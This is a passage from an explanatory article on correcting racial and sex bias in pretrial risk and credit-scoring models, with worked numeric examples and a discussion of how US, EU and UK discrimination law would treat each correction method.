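The legal scholar Talia Gillis objects that the method fails with machine learning. She used a lasso regression, which drops features that add little to the prediction. The regression kept race in some random samples of the data and dropped it in others, so the size of the correction depended on the sample.

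Yang and Dobbie reply that a developer can remove race from each feature before the program receives it. The usual way is to subtract the group's average from each person's value. In the invented court, where 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B have a missed date, the adjusted values are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an earlier date | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Did not miss one | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

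The adjusted feature is uncorrelated with group, so a weighted sum cannot use it as a proxy. But each of the four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could use them to identify everybody's group. The court would also have to know a new defendant's group to adjust her features in the same way. The reply therefore works for weighted sums but does not fully answer Gillis for flexible models.

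### Blinding only at deployment

Averaging is one of several methods that use the characteristic in training but not in deployment. Harned and Wallach, whom Yang and Dobbie cite, call this a "middle ground" between ignoring the characteristic and using it openly. The developer needs group data for past cases, but the court does not have to ask new defendants about their race.

A developer can also add a training penalty for differences between the groups' average scores, then deploy the model without a group column. The model can then close the gap only through its other features, and it may adjust people's scores based on a proxy. Suppose missed dates create a 12-point gap, and 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in the North. The model could cancel the gap by taking 20 points off every northerner's score, since the 60-point difference in the groups' northern shares gives 0.6 × 20 = 12.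 Northerners from Group B would benefit, but southerners from Group A would not.

### Altering the training data

Cofone proposes changing the data before training, so that they resemble what the records would look like without structural inequality. He accepts that such data will not represent the real population. One technique, reweighting, counts some past cases more heavily than others. In the earlier hiring example, where managers favoured men over equally qualified women, the developer can give both sexes the overall hiring rate of 30% with these weights:

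| | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| Men rejected | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| Women hired | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Women rejected | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

Copying each applicant with the sex switched also produced hiring rates of 30%, but it left the proxies as predictive as before. Reweighting weakens them. If a degree from a women's college predicted rejection only because the managers rejected women, then after reweighting, 30% of the applicants with that degree are hires, the same share as among everyone else.

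The method requires the protected characteristic for every past case and a judgement about what the rates should have been. When the recorded difference is real, removing it makes predictions worse. In the hardship example, reweighting the outcomes to equalise the rates would hide that more people in Group A have unpredictable shifts and miss court because of them. Related methods have often failed on collections of court judgments.

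### Adjusting the outputs

A court that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it but can still adjust its scores, most directly by using a different cut-off for each group. This can equalise detention rates or error rates, but the court must know each defendant's group when it decides. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that such methods may treat similar people differently. With cut-offs of 40% for Group A and 30% for Group B, a defendant who scores 35% is released if she belongs to Group A but detained if she belongs to Group B.

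Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a correction that works without knowing the person's group. It runs the model twice for each person, once as a member of each group, and averages the two scores. In the invented court, a defendant with a missed date scores 40% as a member of Group A and 30% as a member of Group B, so she gets 35%. Averaging out group after training gives the same result. For a model that only adds up weights, the two methods always rank people in the same order.

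Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on the COMPAS data with models they trained themselves. These are the results for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Correction | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 23.6 points | 20.3 points |
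| Counterfactual averaging | 66.5% | 16.3 points | 13.1 points |
| Equalised odds adjustment | 62.0% | 3.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Changing borderline decisions | 65.4% | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

Averaging barely reduced accuracy but left about two thirds of each gap. The other two corrections nearly closed the gaps, but they use each defendant's race. Arévalo and Oliva show that averaging achieves demographic parity if the features are independent of group membership. This assumption, which they call mild, is very strong in practice because it means that the data contain no proxies.

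They also state that the remaining gap in error rates can be at most half the average change in score when a person's group is switched. That cannot be true in general. If a model ignores race, switching race does not change its scores, so the limit would be zero, but COMPAS ignores race and had very unequal false positive rates. Counterfactual averaging also could not improve COMPAS, because the two scores it averaged would be identical.

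### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Because equally accurate models can treat groups differently, a developer can train many versions with different features or settings, discard those that are clearly less accurate than the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. She needs group data to compare the versions, but none of them has to use group membership as a feature. This approach sacrifices little accuracy, but there may be no version that narrows the gap.

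The search can also select a version whose gap looks small only by chance. Suppose 20 versions all have a true gap of 10 points, and the measured gaps vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measurements are independent, the lowest will typically be about 6 points, and the developer will report an improvement that does not exist. She should therefore measure the selected version's gap again on new cases. In the Cook County study, a small change to the training data sharply reduced one model's gap.

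In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) warn against limiting the search for less discriminatory alternatives to algorithms, because using no algorithm may be one such alternative.

### Real differences and estimation errors

Most of these corrections aim to reduce a gap between groups without first asking how much of it is real. Sargeant and Magnusson, who write mainly about UK law, propose a measure that tries to separate the two. They define a person's estimation error as:

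error = estimated probability − true probability

A model meets "conditional estimation parity" if, among people with the same legitimate features, its average error is the same in every group. Groups may have different scores if their true risks differ, but the model must not overestimate one group's risk relative to another's.

The hardship example shows why the comparison has to be among similar people. The model that used only postcode gave average scores of 24.2% to Group A and 19.8% to Group B, while the true rates were 28% and 16%, so it seems to underestimate Group A's risk. But among people without the hardship, whose true risk is 10%, the average error is 14.2 points in Group A and 9.8 points in Group B. Among people with the hardship, scores are also 4.3 points higher in Group A. The measure detects an unfairness that the overall averages do not show, but an auditor can calculate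 it only with data on the hardship.

Averaging out group membership gives everyone in the example a score of 22%. Among people with the same hardship status, the errors are then equal in both groups, so the model meets the condition. But because everyone has the same score, the model can't help decide whom to release. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore recommend both comparing errors and making the model as accurate as possible.

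Nobody observes a person's true probability of missing trial or defaulting on a loan. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that courts can reason about it much as they already decide whether a difference in treatment is legitimate. They illustrate this with a decision of Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal.

In that case, a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, first language, age and place of residence. The bank did not ask about his income or finances. It would have granted the credit if he had been a woman. It also gave Swedish speakers higher scores than Finnish speakers.

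The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but said the bank had to assess the applicant himself, using facts such as his income, spending, debts, assets and employment. The bank had no evidence that data about an area showed whether a particular resident could repay a loan. Using age might have been acceptable for young people with little credit history, but not in this case. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce the ban.

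Sargeant and Magnusson treat the difference between language groups as estimation error, because the tribunal found no legitimate difference in creditworthiness. This is less convincing for sex, which the tribunal excluded because the law forbids insurers and lenders to use it, not because anyone had shown that it did not predict repayment. If sex does predict repayment, leaving it out creates estimation error in the statistical sense. The law may still require leaving it out, but the measure of estimation error then combines a factual question with a legal one.

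### How would the law see each correction?

No court has settled how discrimination law applies to most of these methods. The likely answers depend mainly on whether a court uses a person's own group to decide her case.

| Correction | Uses the person's own group to decide? | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging out, before or after training | No | Arguable, untested | Probably lawful, untested |
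| Altering the training data | No | Arguable, untested | Probably lawful, untested |
| Separate cut-offs | Yes | Probably unlawful | Probably direct discrimination |
| Choosing a less discriminatory model | No | Probably lawful if done before use | Lawful, and may be necessary |
| Measuring better variables | No | Lawful | Lawful if data protection rules allow it |

American courts apply strict scrutiny when the government classifies people by race, which requires the government to show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Yang and Dobbie argue that averaging should not trigger this test, because two defendants with the same features always get the same score. They compare averaging to the census, which collects data on race without distributing benefits or burdens by race. Cofone similarly argues that altering the training data changes the information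 a model receives, not the way it decides about a person.

Prince and Schwarcz describe averaging as explicitly discriminating by group to prevent discriminatory effects. A white defendant charged with drink-driving could make a similar complaint about the New York model. The correction reduces the benefit he gets from that charge from 7.2 points to 6.4, and the developer made the change because of race. Yang and Dobbie could answer that a Black defendant with the same charge loses the same 0.8 points. Their argument is plausible, but they made it in 2020, before the Supreme Court's ruling on university admissions made racial classifications harder to defend.

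Separate cut-offs are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate would have been immediately eligible for promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them under Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court also noted that employers may not rescore a test based on candidates' race.

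Scholars disagree about what *Ricci* means for algorithms. Hellman regards setting different cut-offs by race as disparate treatment, as do Harned and Wallach. Jason Bent argues that the law should allow some direct use of race as "algorithmic affirmative action", and that repairing a biased algorithm differs from discarding it. A developer who compares models before deploying one is in a stronger position under *Ricci*, because she does not take away a result that anyone has already earned.

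Xiang would ask instead whether the developer uses race to create a causal link between race and the decision or to cancel one. This test fits American statutes that forbid decisions made "because of" a protected characteristic. But it works only if the developer knows which links in the data are causal and courts accept the developer's good purpose as relevant.

In the UK, a good purpose is no defence to direct discrimination, "however benign the motives of the people involved", as the Supreme Court judge Lady Hale put it (quoted by Sargeant and Magnusson). A bank that accepts women at a lower score than men therefore discriminates directly against the men it refuses, unless a specific exception applies. EU law allows some positive action to compensate for disadvantage, but it gives no general permission to adjust scores by group.

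UK law generally allows a decision-maker to know or consider a protected characteristic, provided no one is treated worse because of it. Averaging and altered training data are therefore easier to defend than separate cut-offs, although Sargeant and Magnusson say there is no UK guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions. The feature weights must also be lawful. If a model uses pregnancy against an applicant, averaging out sex does not help, because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex.

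Data rules can block a correction before discrimination law becomes relevant. American credit regulations generally stop lenders from asking for an applicant's race, so a lender may be unable to take the first step of averaging. In the EU, a developer could rely on the AI Act's exception for correcting bias if she meets its conditions.

### Better variables, or no model

When a proxy stands in for something measurable, the developer can record that thing directly. The court in the hardship example could ask about unpredictable shifts, and the Finnish bank could have asked about income. Since the *Test-Achats* ruling, European insurers have had to look for information more directly related to risk than a customer's sex.

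Collecting better data about each person is usually the easiest correction to defend in court, and it can make the model more accurate. But the court or company has to collect more personal information, check that people answer truthfully, and wait for enough outcomes to refit the model. This may not be practical for every decision. For example, the Finnish bank's loans were tied to individual online purchases, which made detailed background checks difficult. Better data also won't remove any real difference in risk between the groups.

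Sargeant and Magnusson recommend not deploying a model if unjustified differences remain after the developer has added better features. The court would then need another way to decide, and human judges can also treat groups unequally.

A change in the law can remove the need for a prediction. In April 2019 New York passed a reform that ended money bail and pretrial detention for nearly all misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. When the law requires release, a defendant's postcode cannot keep her in jail through a risk score, though it can still affect whether the police arrest her and which offence they charge.
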